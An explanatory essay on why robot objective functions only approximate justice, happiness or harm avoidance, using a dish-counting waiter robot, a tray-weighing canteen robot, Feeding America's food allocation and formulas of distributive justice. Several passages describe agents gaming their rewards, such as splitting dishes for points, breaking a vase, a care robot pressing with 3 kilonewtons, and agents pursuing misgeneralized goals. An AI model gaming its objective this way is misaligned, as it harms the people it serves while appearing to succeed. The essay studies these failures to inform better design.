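# Why a robot's objective function can only approximate justice, happiness or the avoidance of harm

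## What a robot's objective function says and what it leaves out

An objective function is a formula that gives each outcome or course of action a number. A robot that uses one scores its possible behaviors and picks the one with the highest number (or the lowest, if the formula adds up penalties). The formula lets a computer search for good behavior and an engineer measure how good it is.

People who live or work near robots want the robots to treat them fairly, make them happy and do no harm, but nobody has managed to state these wishes exactly. Philosophers have long held rival theories of justice, happiness and harm. Whoever writes the robot's formula has to choose one meaning for each term it uses, and then something a camera or a scale can measure to represent it. The robot pursues the result of those choices. Moral philosophy is needed as much as robotics to judge how far that result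 strays from justice, happiness or the avoidance of harm, and whether a better formula would fix the problem.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, treat "objective function", "cost function", "loss function" and "reward function" as roughly equivalent names for the formula. The main difference is that designers want a reward to go up and a cost or loss to go down.

### The usual form

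A state is a description of the robot and its surroundings at one moment: where the robot stands, what it is carrying, which glasses on the table are whole. An action is something the robot can do next, such as driving forward or lowering a plate, and it leads to a new state. A feature is a number that a computer can work out from states and actions, for instance the distance to the nearest wall or the energy spent in the last second. The reward is the number a learning robot receives at each step. In its usual form, which Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, write out for a self-driving car, the reward at step *t* is a weighted sum of features:

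$$R_t = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

The objective is the total over time:

$$U = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives after 60 steps counts for about 55% as much as the same reward now. Some designers leave out the discount and add up the rewards.

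The weights set how much of one goal the robot will give up to gain more of another. Suppose a car has to change lanes quickly to make a turn. It brakes and merges behind the next car if its weights put safety far above efficiency, but speeds up and cuts in front if they favor efficiency. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since multiplying them all by ten doesn't change how the car ranks its options.

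Using a weighted sum does not formally restrict what a designer can express, because the features can be as complicated as anyone likes, as Huang and colleagues point out in a footnote. A designer could write down a single feature named "fairness", give it the weight 1, and have a complete objective function, but nobody could compute it. The difficulty lies in computing the features, and those that designers can compute are mostly proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the thing people care about, as when a canteen robot uses the weight of the trays in place of a fair share. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) write that goals such as "maximize happiness" are "typically not directly measurable", so their method replaces each goal with one or more variables that are. In their driving example, peak acceleration or jerk replaces collisions, and a passenger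 satisfaction score replaces discomfort.

Weighted sums are still the standard form of reward function. The tasks in *Space Robotics Bench* (2025), a set of simulated problems for robots in space, combine rewards for subgoals such as approaching a target with penalties for jerky motion, strong contact forces and wasted propellant. Language models now write many reward functions as program code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that most of this code is also a weighted sum, and that later rounds of revision mainly tune that sum.

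The newer alternative is a trained evaluator, a single model that takes video of the robot and the instruction and returns a score. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, count 114 methods of this kind. They tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots and found that the moment-by-moment scores track how far an execution has run more closely than whether the task's conditions are met. These scores are also proxies, although they are learned rather than chosen by hand.

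### A waiter that earns one point per dish

*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives a simple example of a robot that waits on a dining table. The robot gets a reward of 1 whenever it serves a dish and 0 otherwise, and discounting future rewards makes it efficient. This formula has one feature with one weight, and at first sight it describes a waiter's job fairly well.

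They then list what could go wrong. The robot might track dirt and oil onto the furniture, even if it could clean itself first, because cleaning would lower its total. With γ at 0.99, a dish that arrives after 10 steps adds 0.90 to the total. If the robot first spends 50 steps cleaning its wheels, the same dish adds 0.55, every later dish loses value as well, and the clean wheels add nothing. In its hurry the robot might also knock over a cabinet of wine bottles, or slide plates across the table into the glasses. If the electricity fails, it goes on serving when it should help or at least keep out of the way. It may bring empty plates, half-finished dishes or food that nobody wants. It may also divide one dish into several smaller ones, since pasta that earns 1 point in a bowl earns nearly 4 when served on four saucers.

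The formula has no term for the dirt, the broken glass or the power cut. It has a term that applies to the empty plates and the saucers, but that term counts the wrong thing. A designer could add terms for the omissions, say minus 5 for a broken glass, but the robot will then break a glass whenever doing so gains it more than five points' worth of dishes. Somebody therefore has to decide how many dinners a glass is worth, and then how many a stained sofa is worth.

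The list of such terms has no natural end. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) compares this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence in which a description of what an action changes must also cover everything it leaves unchanged. Designers remember to specify the task but forget their other wishes about a room, because an ordinary room already satisfies most of them. For the same reason, a robot can infer some of those wishes from the state of the room.

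What an objective function leaves out matters even when the robot can predict exactly what its actions will do. In a second example from Shah and Krasheninnikov, a woman named Alice sends her robot to a purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot has a complete and correct model of its world, a small grid, so it predicts that the vase will break. But the objective function gives equally quick arrivals the same score whether or not the vase breaks, so the robot takes the shorter path through the vase. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) makes the general point that designers know their objective function is a proxy for what they want, but from the system's "point of view" the function and the true objective are identical.

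*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's standard reward, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on a separate measure meant to reflect human preferences.

### Three places where the gap opens

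The specification gap is the difference between how the objective function ranks courses of action and the ranking implied by the concept behind it. The definition uses rankings because the function's numbers mean little on their own. Finding two courses of action that people and the function rank in opposite orders is enough to show that a gap exists.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined nine reward functions for self-driving cars, all published in respected conferences and journals. They compared how each function scored a car that drives well until it crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. The researchers then calculated how rare collisions would have to be before each function ranked driving above staying parked. None of the nine required safer driving than that of a legally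 drunk 16- or 17-year-old, though one came from a racing game, where the standard hardly applies. All eight teams that described their design process had written a linear reward and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This procedure tests the function only on the behavior the car happens to try.

A gap can open when someone turns the concept into a definition, when someone turns the definition into a measurement, and when the robot learns from the measurement what to pursue. The waiter can illustrate all of them:

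- From concept to definition: "good service" becomes "guests get the dishes they ordered, quickly", and the guest who wanted a leisurely evening drops out.
- From definition to measurement: the robot counts every plate it sets down as a dish served, so an empty plate counts.
- From measurement to pursuit: the robot trains in a room where the guests always sit by the window, and it goes on carrying plates to the window after they have moved.

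Social scientists, who have long had to put numbers on things like democracy or ideology, separate defining a concept from measuring it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this separation to the evaluation of generative AI. They start from a "background concept", the full range of meanings a word has, narrow it to an explicit definition, and only then build an instrument that measures what the definition describes. A reward function is such an instrument, so the scheme applies to robots with little change. It keeps disputes about meaning separate from disputes about measurement. Guests and cooks can argue about what good service is without reading any code, while checking whether the plate counter measures it takes different evidence and skills. If nobody writes the definition down, whoever writes the code still chooses a meaning, but few of the people it affects will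 find it there.

Rudner and Toner divide the problem a little differently, into three specifications, using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is the full wish, that the mug arrives in time and nothing breaks. The design specification is the formula someone wrote, perhaps with penalties for slowness and for putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. Their step from ideal to design includes both choosing a meaning and choosing how to measure it.

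Even when a learning robot's formula measures the right thing, training may produce a robot whose behavior fits some other objective. This stretches the definition of the gap somewhat, because the ranking to compare with the concept is then the one the robot acts on. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe a simulated agent that earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert partner always showed it the way. The agent learned to follow its partner, and when the researchers swapped in one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it kept following and collected one negative reward after another, although those rewards were visible to it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells a similar case from a video game, in which an agent earned reward only for collecting a coin that was always at the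 end of the level during training. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent still ran to the end of the level.

Current robots can similarly give too little weight to spoken or written commands. In the experiments of *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), policies (the trained programs that choose a robot's actions) received an instruction to pick up a different object from the one that usually went with the scene. Although both objects were in plain view, every policy picked up the usual one most of the time. The instruction changed the action predictions inside the network but had too little influence on the final movement.

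### Bugs, sensor faults and clumsiness

Ordinary faults can leave the dining room in the same mess. If a programmer types a plus instead of a minus, the robot earns points for broken glasses. This is a bug, because the formula on paper was right but the code computes a different one. If a greasy lens makes the camera mistake a shadow for a plate, the fault is in the sensor. If the robot drops the soup because its grip is weak, the problem is skill, since the formula already ranks soup on the floor below soup on the table.

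Better code, a clean lens and more practice fix these faults without changing the robot's objective. They don't fix the waiter's problem, which lies in the objective itself. Even with flawless code, perfect cameras and a steady hand, a robot that earns one point per dish still divides the pasta, and does it faster. Shah and Krasheninnikov likewise separate the problems on their list from problems of robustness, meaning failures under unfamiliar conditions.

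A gap is hardest to tell from a lack of skill when learning is involved, because both show up as bad behavior in a new situation. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by looking at what the agent can still do. When they turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it lost the ability to navigate and got stuck near the top of the map. When it followed the misleading partner, it still steered around every obstacle but went to the wrong spheres. The second failure was worse for its score, because an agent that stands still or moves at random usually ends near zero, while this one ended with a large negative total.

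### Why fairness is harder than point B

An engineer can write "move to point B" as a formula with almost no loss of meaning. The formula might define arrival as "within two centimeters of these coordinates", which few people would dispute. Position sensors measure almost exactly what people mean by arrival, and anyone can look and see whether the robot has arrived. What the formula still leaves out is how the robot should treat its surroundings, such as not knocking over a vase on the way.

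The task "be fair" is itself hard to specify. Wallach and colleagues note that abstract concepts cannot be measured directly, that their meanings are often contested, and that there are no agreed labels for checking a measurement. The lack of labels may be the worst of these problems because it lets errors go unnoticed. People can see when a robot stops a meter short of point B and fix it, but a robot that divides things by a poor formula for fairness can run for years while scoring well on that formula.

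There is some evidence that the vaguer a goal is, the less agreement there is about whether a robot has met it. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of its authors watched videos of simulated robots and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so in the way they expected. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion (1 would be perfect agreement) but only 0.54 for manner. Human ratings of completion also correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.36 on tasks of caring for a patient. The study is very small, with only two raters, but "done in the expected way" is a much plainer idea than justice, so agreement about justice would probably be no higher.

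Shi and Knox assume that some set of measurable variables captures each objective, and suggest that where none does, designers might redefine the objective. This is sensible for a taxi, where "a pleasant ride" can become "a ride without jolts" with little loss to the passenger. Redefining fairness as something a sensor can measure would also give the robot a quantity to maximize, but the designer would still have to show that this quantity is fairness.

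## The canteen robot that weighs trays

A canteen robot that has to share food justly shows the specification gap using simple arithmetic. The example is hypothetical and uses round numbers, but a large American charity divided donated food in much the same way for more than fifteen years.

The robot fills trays on a scale. Its designer decides that a just division gives everyone the same amount and that "amount" means weight, then tells the robot to make this sum as low as possible:

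$$J = (w_1 - \bar{w})^2 + (w_2 - \bar{w})^2 + (w_3 - \bar{w})^2 + (w_4 - \bar{w})^2$$

Here $w_1$ is the weight of the food on the first diner's tray, and $\bar{w}$ is the average over all four trays. Squaring the differences stops a tray that is too heavy from canceling out one that is too light. It also makes large differences count far more than small ones, so one tray 100 g from the average adds as much to the sum as a hundred trays 10 g from it. The robot must hand out everything in the pots, because four empty trays would also score zero.

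Today there is a kilogram of stew and a kilogram of broth for four diners: Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev. The robot gives each of them exactly 500 g, so the sum is zero, a perfect score. Ana and Ben have stew, at 150 kcal per 100 g, so each gets 750 kcal. Chloe and Dev have broth, at 30 kcal per 100 g, so each gets only 150 kcal, which is too little for lunch.

The formula can also prefer the worse of two lunches. Suppose the robot could instead give everyone half stew and half broth, but with a slightly unsteady hand:

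| Division | Ana and Ben, each | Chloe and Dev, each | Score by weight | Score by calories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stew for two, broth for two | 500 g, 750 kcal | 500 g, 150 kcal | 0 | 360,000 |
| Half and half for everyone | 510 g, 459 kcal | 490 g, 441 kcal | 400 | 324 |

Lower scores are better, so a robot that goes by weight chooses the first row to avoid differences of 20 g. Almost anyone who wanted a fair lunch would choose the second.

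### Five repairs

The designer can keep the shape of the formula and change what goes into it. Let $x$ stand for whatever the robot counts on each tray:

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{4} (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

So far $x$ has been grams of food. The obvious fix is to use calories instead. The robot then needs to recognize each dish and look up its recipe, because a scale can't distinguish stew from broth. With that information it can serve everyone 250 g of each, which comes to 450 kcal a tray and brings the score back to zero. The trays now hold equal calories, but calories are still a proxy for nourishment. If the kitchen had a bag of sugar, the robot could leave the stew with Ana and Ben and stir 150 g of sugar into each bowl of broth. That would close the 600 kcal gap and also give a perfect score of zero.

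Suppose that Dev is allergic to the celery in the stew. His equal tray holds 450 kcal, of which he can eat 75. The designer changes $x$ to the calories a diner can safely eat. The robot again gets a perfect score, this time by giving Dev all the broth, worth 300 kcal, and each of the others 200 g of stew, also worth 300 kcal. The remaining 400 g of stew has to go somewhere. Stew on Dev's tray doesn't affect the score, so the robot gives him the largest helping, even though it could make him ill.

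The remedy is a constraint, a limit the robot must respect whatever it would gain by breaking it. Here, the robot must not put stew on Dev's tray. Its best option is then to serve Dev 300 kcal and each of the others 500 kcal, which leaves Dev with a liter of broth to drink. This scores 30,000, far worse than the zero the robot scored by endangering him.

The weight of the food a diner returns doesn't show how many calories she ate. Ana is served 250 g of stew and 250 g of broth, and returns half of the food by weight. She has had 375 kcal if she ate the stew and 75 kcal if she drank the broth, but the scale reads 250 g either way. A camera could tell the two apart, and the designer could change $x$ to calories eaten. But then the robot would treat a diner with a small appetite as underserved and give her more food the next day. If $x$ were calories served instead, a diner who found the food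 inedible would count as well fed. The right count depends on why the food came back, which neither the camera nor the scale records.

Chloe missed breakfast, which gave the other three 400 kcal each. If the robot counts the whole morning instead of one meal, it should bring everyone to 750 kcal. It can do this by serving Chloe 500 g of stew and each of the others a mixture of stew and broth containing 350 kcal. All four trays again weigh 500 g, so the original formula gives this lunch the same perfect score as the first one. But to serve this lunch, the robot needs a record of who ate what, and somebody has to decide how far back the record goes, since a day is no more natural a cutoff than a week. The record would also miss anything Chloe may have eaten at home.

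The last repair corrects for the plates, because Ben's is ceramic and weighs 300 g more than the plastic ones. If the robot equalizes the readings from the scale under each tray, Ben gets 275 g of food and the others get 575 g each. The robot can subtract the weight of the empty plate, or weigh the food as it leaves the pot. Chef Robotics' *The future of meal assembly is automation* describes the company's own food-serving robots as using the second method, with a scale under each pan to measure what the robot takes out. Soup that drips on the floor then counts as served, and the company uses a camera to check where the food lands.

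Everyone agrees that the plate shouldn't count as food, so better weighing solves that problem completely. The broth, the allergy, the leftovers and the missed breakfast raise the question of what a fair share is a share of, which better weighing can't answer.

### What a fair share is a share of

Philosophers treat this as a separate question. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) divides a theory of distributive justice into a principle, which sets the basis on which people receive things, and a currency, which specifies what they receive. The usual candidates for the currency are resources, welfare and capabilities (roughly, what a person is able to do and be). All five repairs change the currency, or how the robot measures it, and leave the principle unchanged. Whether to divide the currency equally, by need or to the benefit of the worst off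 is a separate choice.

Grams and calories are both resources, which the same paper describes as things people use to reach valuable states, such as "being well-nourished". Dev's allergy shows why the distinction between resources and states matters in a canteen, because the same bowl of stew nourishes Ana and does him no good. As the designer repairs the formula, $x$ depends less on facts about the tray, which a sensor can read, and more on facts about the diner, which it mostly can't. A designer who thinks welfare is the right currency would also have to ask how much each diner enjoys lunch.

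The robot may distribute more than food. *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) notes that researchers have studied how robots should allocate gaze, attention and objects among the people around them. A canteen robot could give everyone the same number of calories and still serve the same table first every day.

*Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human–computer interaction* (2026) examines Robots for Social Justice, a framework to guide roboticists in enhancing people's capabilities through an equitable distribution of opportunities and resources. The framework is most detailed about who should benefit, but it doesn't specify the basis of distribution, so a canteen designer who adopted it would still have to decide what to put in place of $x$.

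### A charity that counted pounds

Feeding America is a nonprofit that passes donated food to about 210 regional food banks, which supply soup kitchens and pantries across the United States. Until 2005 it allocated the food by weight. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes that system and its replacement. Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, sat on the committee that designed the replacement, so his account is well informed but not neutral.

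Each food bank had a "Goal Factor", roughly the number of poor people in its area compared with the national average, adjusted for how often people at different income levels use food banks. Feeding America compared the pounds each food bank had received with its Goal Factor and put the one furthest behind at the head of a queue. When a truckload came in, that food bank got a call and had four to six hours to accept or decline it. Then Feeding America recalculated the queue.

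The queue was meant to offer every client in the country the same number of pounds of food, and it did so almost exactly. Prendergast found that a food bank with a Goal Factor 1% higher received 1.01% more pounds.

But Prendergast (2015) points out in an early draft, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, that a pound of potato chips counted the same as a pound of frozen chicken. The only exceptions were that fresh produce did not count against a food bank's position, and that a food bank that had just received something especially good, such as hamburgers, might not get meat at its next turn. The committee kept bringing up the food bank in Idaho, which was offered potatoes when it already had a warehouse full of them.

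Feeding America had two of the canteen's other problems as well. If a food bank refused a load, Feeding America counted the load as received, much as a robot might count food that a diner sends back. It did this because donors wanted the food off their loading docks and Feeding America needed somebody to take it, which had nothing to do with hunger. Only about a quarter of the food banks' supply came through the queue. Like Chloe's toast, the rest came from elsewhere, and Feeding America knew little about it. Some food banks had generous manufacturers nearby and others had almost nobody, yet the formula gave both kinds the same pounds per client.

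Measuring by weight had advantages. According to the 2015 draft, food banks widely saw the old system as fair, partly because the measures were transparent. Feeding America often stuck to the rules even when it expected a food bank to refuse an offer, so that nobody could suspect favoritism. Prendergast thinks offering everyone the same thing was probably close to the best the organization could do given what it knew at the time. It could have given each kind of food its own value in the formula, as the canteen designer does with calories, but it knew too little about food banks' preferences to set those values.

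### Letting food banks bid

The committee met for more than a year. One member, the director of a food bank in Michigan, told Prendergast at the start that he was a socialist and did not believe in markets. The group still chose a market, with an artificial currency called shares that food banks could spend only on food.

Every food bank received a starting budget of shares in proportion to its Goal Factor. On weekdays Feeding America listed around 50 truckloads, and food banks submitted sealed bids in two daily auctions, with the highest bidder paying what it bid. At midnight the system redistributed the shares spent that day among all the food banks, again in proportion to Goal Factor. Smaller food banks could borrow shares or join with others to bid for part of a truck. For loads that nobody wanted, food banks could bid below zero and earn up to 2,000 shares for taking one. Food banks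 could also sell their own surplus, such as potatoes from Idaho.

The prices show that weight was a poor measure of a donation's value to food banks. Between 2005 and 2011, one pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. This was because food banks already had so much produce from other sources that an extra pound was worth almost nothing to them, not because they thought cereal was 49 times as nourishing. Diapers sold for more than three times the price of the median good, but if Feeding America had replaced pounds with calories in 2005, it would have ranked diapers below potato chips because diapers contain no calories.

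Food banks used their new freedom to receive very different amounts. A quarter of them received less than half as many pounds as the queue would have given them, while another quarter got twice as many. This fails badly by the old objective of equal pounds for equal need, but Prendergast counts it as a gain because well-stocked food banks were spending their shares on small amounts of the food they lacked. They also left some shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. Compared with the old system, the poorly supplied food banks received 66% more of the cheaper kinds of food and 10% more of the expensive kinds.

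Prendergast's *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), the final version of the study, estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Small food banks, which the committee had worried about most, got 72% more pounds per client than large ones "at little nutritional cost". Donations rose by over 100 million pounds, though the 2015 draft warns that such an increase may have many causes.

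The new system still uses the Goal Factor to define need. If it undercounts poor people somewhere, their food bank gets too few shares, and bidding well can't make up for that. The designers foresaw this and set up a committee to hear appeals from places with unusual needs, such as after a hurricane or a factory closure. By the time of the 2017 article, no food bank had appealed. Prendergast takes this as a sign that smaller food banks were doing well. That is plausible, but the absence of appeals is weak evidence that the Goal Factor measures need correctly.

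Feeding America also still uses weight to decide how many new shares to create. When the total weight of donations rises by 5%, it issues 5% more shares to keep prices steady, whether the extra food is pasta or soda. The committee thought adjusting for quality would be too complicated. Ignoring quality matters less than it did under the queue, because weight now affects the general level of prices and no longer decides who gets what.

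The auction also records the preferences of food bank staff rather than those of hungry people. Prendergast's 2015 draft says any such scheme assumes that what participants are willing to bid matches the organization's aims. Food bank directors presumably know their clients far better than a national office does, but their bids also reflect their trucks, fridges and storage space.

Feeding America still runs the auction. In late 2025, Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* described a Missouri food bank's attempt to get baby formula after a government shutdown had disrupted the usual programs. The Missouri food bank won a load of snacks for 3,000 shares, but the formula went to a food bank in New York for 40,000, more than the Missouri food bank had. The winning bid showed how badly food banks wanted the formula, but the bidding did not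 increase the supply.

Feeding America's *Medically Tailored Grocery Nutrition Standards* (2026), for sick clients, build on guidelines that rank foods by sodium, saturated fat and sugar. Over two decades the charity has measured donated food by weight, by what food banks will bid for it and by its effect on people with chronic disease, and each measure ranks the same truckloads differently.

### When weight is the right thing to count

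Weight is still a good measure of quantity. Yanco's *The "Hors d'oeuvres, Anyone?" Event* describes a 1997 competition for robot waiters. The robot that won the technical round had a sensor that weighed its serving tray, which it used to detect when the food was running low.

Weight also works when people get the same dish and care about getting the same amount. The restaurant chain Chipotle faced complaints about small portions, and a Wells Fargo analyst bought and weighed 75 burrito bowls. *Chipotle unveils team of robots that will make your food* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that the weights varied by up to 87% and that online orders were particularly light. Customers who pay the same price for a lighter bowl have a fair complaint, and a scale can confirm it. But total weight wouldn't reveal that a bowl had extra rice and hardly any guacamole. The machine Chipotle was testing avoids this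 problem by dispensing a set amount of each ingredient.

Competition rules for food robots also rely on weight. One task in the Food Topping Challenge, held at a 2024 robotics conference, was to top ten bowls of rice with salmon roe and pickled ginger. Judges scored the time taken, the variation in weight between bowls, the appearance and the food lost. *Motion Generation for Food Topping Challenge 2024* (Inami, Konosu and colleagues, 2025) describes the robot that won this task. It copied movements that human operators had demonstrated, at twice the speed, and finished in 257 seconds. The weights of its bowls had a standard deviation of 7%, the smallest of any team, so a typical bowl was about 7% above or below the average. The variation was small partly because the operators had taught the robot to smooth the surface of the roe with the back of the ladle before scooping.

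All ten bowls held the same things, so equal weight meant equal portions. The organizers had no reason to measure calories, especially since the roe was artificial. In a second task, the robot moved pieces of imitation fried chicken into a container and was scored on the number of pieces. Each piece weighed between 8 and 12 g, so one container could weigh up to 50% more than another with the same count. This difference hardly matters in a test of gripping, but someone buying chicken by the piece would care about it.

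The case for measuring weight is strongest when portions are prescribed. Project Open Hand, a San Francisco nonprofit, prepares meals for older adults and people with serious illnesses such as cancer and heart disease, and two robots now help fill its trays. *How Project Open Hand Makes Medically Tailored Meals With Chef’s AI-Enabled Robots*, published by the manufacturer, Chef Robotics, reports that volunteers used to portion the food with scoops that measure volume, and the weights varied. The robots weigh every scoop and complete up to 4,550 servings a week. According to the company, too large a helping can give chronically ill clients too much of an ingredient they should limit. The company is describing its own product, but its reasoning is sound.

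Project Open Hand's *Meals and groceries* gives the target for its meals as a diet with less than 2,300 mg of sodium a day. If a 300 g portion of a dish contains 600 mg of sodium, three portions a day contain 1,800 mg. If whoever fills the trays makes each portion 30% too heavy, the total rises to 2,340 mg, which is over the limit. Sodium is what matters here, and it rises in exact proportion to weight only while the recipe stays the same, so it helps to weigh each ingredient separately.

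The robot's target can be a simple weight because other people have already worked out the nutrition. Food & Friends' *Menu Planning Infographic 2024* (2024) shows how another provider of meals for seriously ill people does this. Its dietitians start from a daily average of 1,800 kcal, 80 g of protein and no more than 2,000 mg of sodium. They analyze the nutrients in each recipe, then adjust and taste it with the chefs. Once people have fixed a recipe and portion size in this way, a robot that hits 300 g delivers the right protein and sodium without measuring either.

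Somebody also has to match the meal to the person. Cruz and Luong explain in *Food Connects Us to Our Health* that dietitians at Project Open Hand work one on one with clients to help them choose meals that suit their needs. The same step in the canteen would have kept the stew off Dev's tray before the robot weighed anything.

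## Distributive justice as a formula

A designer who has decided what to count still has to choose a distributive principle, a rule for dividing it. Suppose, as a large simplifying assumption, that the canteen robot could measure how well off each diner is after lunch, on one scale that means the same for everyone. The robot can serve one of three lunches. Lunch X leaves Ana, Ben and Chloe at 6 each, lunch Y at 5, 10 and 15, and lunch Z at 7, 7 and 13. The totals differ because the diners get more out of some dishes than others.

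The table scores the lunches by several well-known formulas, where $u_i$ is one diner's number and $\bar{u}$ is the average of the three.

| Principle | Best lunch has the | X (6, 6, 6) | Y (5, 10, 15) | Z (7, 7, 13) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | lowest $\sum (u_i - \bar{u})^2$ | 0 | 50 | 24 | X |
| Greatest total | highest $\sum u_i$ | 18 | 30 | 27 | Y |
| Maximin | highest $\min u_i$ | 6 | 5 | 7 | Z |
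| Priority, mild | highest $\sum \sqrt{u_i}$ | 7.35 | 9.27 | 8.90 | Y |
| Priority, strong | highest $\sum (-1/u_i)$ | −0.500 | −0.367 | −0.363 | Z |
| Nash product | highest $\prod u_i$ | 216 | 750 | 637 | Y |
| Sufficiency, by headcount | fewest people below 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Y |
| Sufficiency, by shortfall | lowest $\sum \max(0,\, 8 - u_i)$ | 6 | 3 | 2 | Z |

### Equality, the total and the worst off

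The equality formula is the one the robot used on the trays, with welfare in place of grams. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) states the belief behind it, that "it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others". But the formula picks lunch X, which is worse than Z for every diner. A lunch that left every diner with a welfare of 1 would also get a perfect score.

If inequality is bad in itself, then a natural disaster that ruins the better off and helps nobody does some good. Parfit, a British philosopher, calls this the Levelling Down Objection. Most egalitarians reply that they also care how much people have, so they can call the disaster terrible overall. But they still have to say that it improved things in one respect, which many people find impossible to believe. Parfit later wrote in *Another Defence of the Priority View* that the objection has considerable force but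 is not decisive.

An egalitarian who also cares about the total can subtract a penalty for gaps from it. For two people, this gives $u_1 + u_2 - \lambda|u_1 - u_2|$, where λ sets how much equality matters. *Fair navigation planning* (Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) includes this formula in a survey of principles for robots. With three diners and a penalty for the gap between each pair, X scores 18, Y scores 30 − 20λ and Z scores 27 − 12λ. Y scores highest if λ is below 0.375, Z if it is between 0.375 and 0.75, and X if it is above 0.75. The designer can therefore get any of the three lunches by adjusting λ. Parfit concedes that people who value both equality and the total have no principled way to weigh them, and can only claim that a particular decision seems right.

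Utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill onward, set λ to zero and maximize the total. The standard objection is that the total does not depend on who gets what. Parfit compares a population in which everyone is at 150 with one in which half are at 101 and half at 200. The unequal population has the higher average, by half a point, so a utilitarian must prefer it.

Maximin makes the worst-off person's number as high as possible. It comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. In its plain form, no one else's number counts, so lunch X ranks equal to one that leaves the diners at 6, 20 and 20. A common refinement breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, and so on upward. The main objection, which applies even with this refinement, is that maximin allows any loss to the better off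 for a tiny gain to the worst off. It would replace Z with a lunch that left everyone at 7.1, taking 5.9 from Chloe to give Ana and Ben a tenth of a point each.

*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) explains that Rawls applied maximin and his other principles to the "basic structure" of society, which includes its constitution, property law and economy. He wanted institutions to distribute "social primary goods", such as income, wealth and the social conditions for self-respect, rather than welfare. He also gave equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity priority over maximin. Gabriel argues that some AI systems now belong to the basic structure, because they help decide who gets bail, a loan or welfare payments and so pervasively affect people's chances in life. By that test, Rawls's theory might cover software that divided a whole country's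 food aid, but not a robot serving three diners.

### Priority, bargaining and having enough

Parfit takes another case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one disabled child, and can move either to a city where the disabled child would get special treatment or to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel thinks it is still more urgent to help the disabled child, and calls this an egalitarian judgment. Parfit offers a different explanation, which does not assume that the gap between the children is bad in itself. According to what he named the Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

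The formula for the Priority View applies a function that rises more and more slowly to each person's welfare, then adds up the results. With square roots, moving Ana from 5 to 6 adds 0.21 to the score, while moving Chloe from 15 to 16 adds 0.13. Making Chloe worse off without helping anyone always lowers the score, so levelling down never counts as an improvement. But the Priority View leaves the designer to choose how sharply the function bends. Square roots favor Y, while the sharper curve in the table favors Z.

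In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin objects that the Priority View leaves out how people fare compared with one another. Some egalitarians feel guilt or shame about doing well while others do badly. On the Priority View, such a person can regret that the others do badly and that he does too little about it, but he could regret his own position only for not being even better.

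The Nash product multiplies the numbers. Its name comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, and its supporters see it as an estimate of what the parties would agree to. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, point out that maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms, so it works out as a form of priority. They also describe a family of formulas that links it to the others:

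$$W_\alpha = \sum \frac{u_i^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

When α is 0, this is the total. As α approaches 1, it gives the same ranking as the Nash product, and as α grows without limit, it approaches maximin. Of the three lunches, Y ranks highest until α reaches about 1.84, and Z ranks highest after that. X never ranks highest, because every formula in the family ranks a lunch that is better for everyone above it.

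The Nash product helps when the designer doesn't trust that the diners' numbers are on the same scale. If Ana's numbers were all three times as large, every product would triple and the ranking would stay the same, but the option with the highest total would change from Y to Z. The product depends heavily on where zero lies, though. Suppose each diner could get a lunch worth 4 at home, and the robot multiplies their gains over that. Y now scores 1 × 6 × 11 = 66 and Z scores 3 × 3 × 9 = 81, so Z wins. The product also gives anyone near zero something close to a veto. It is higher for a division of 22 each than for one of 1, 100 and 100, although the total is only 66 instead of 201.

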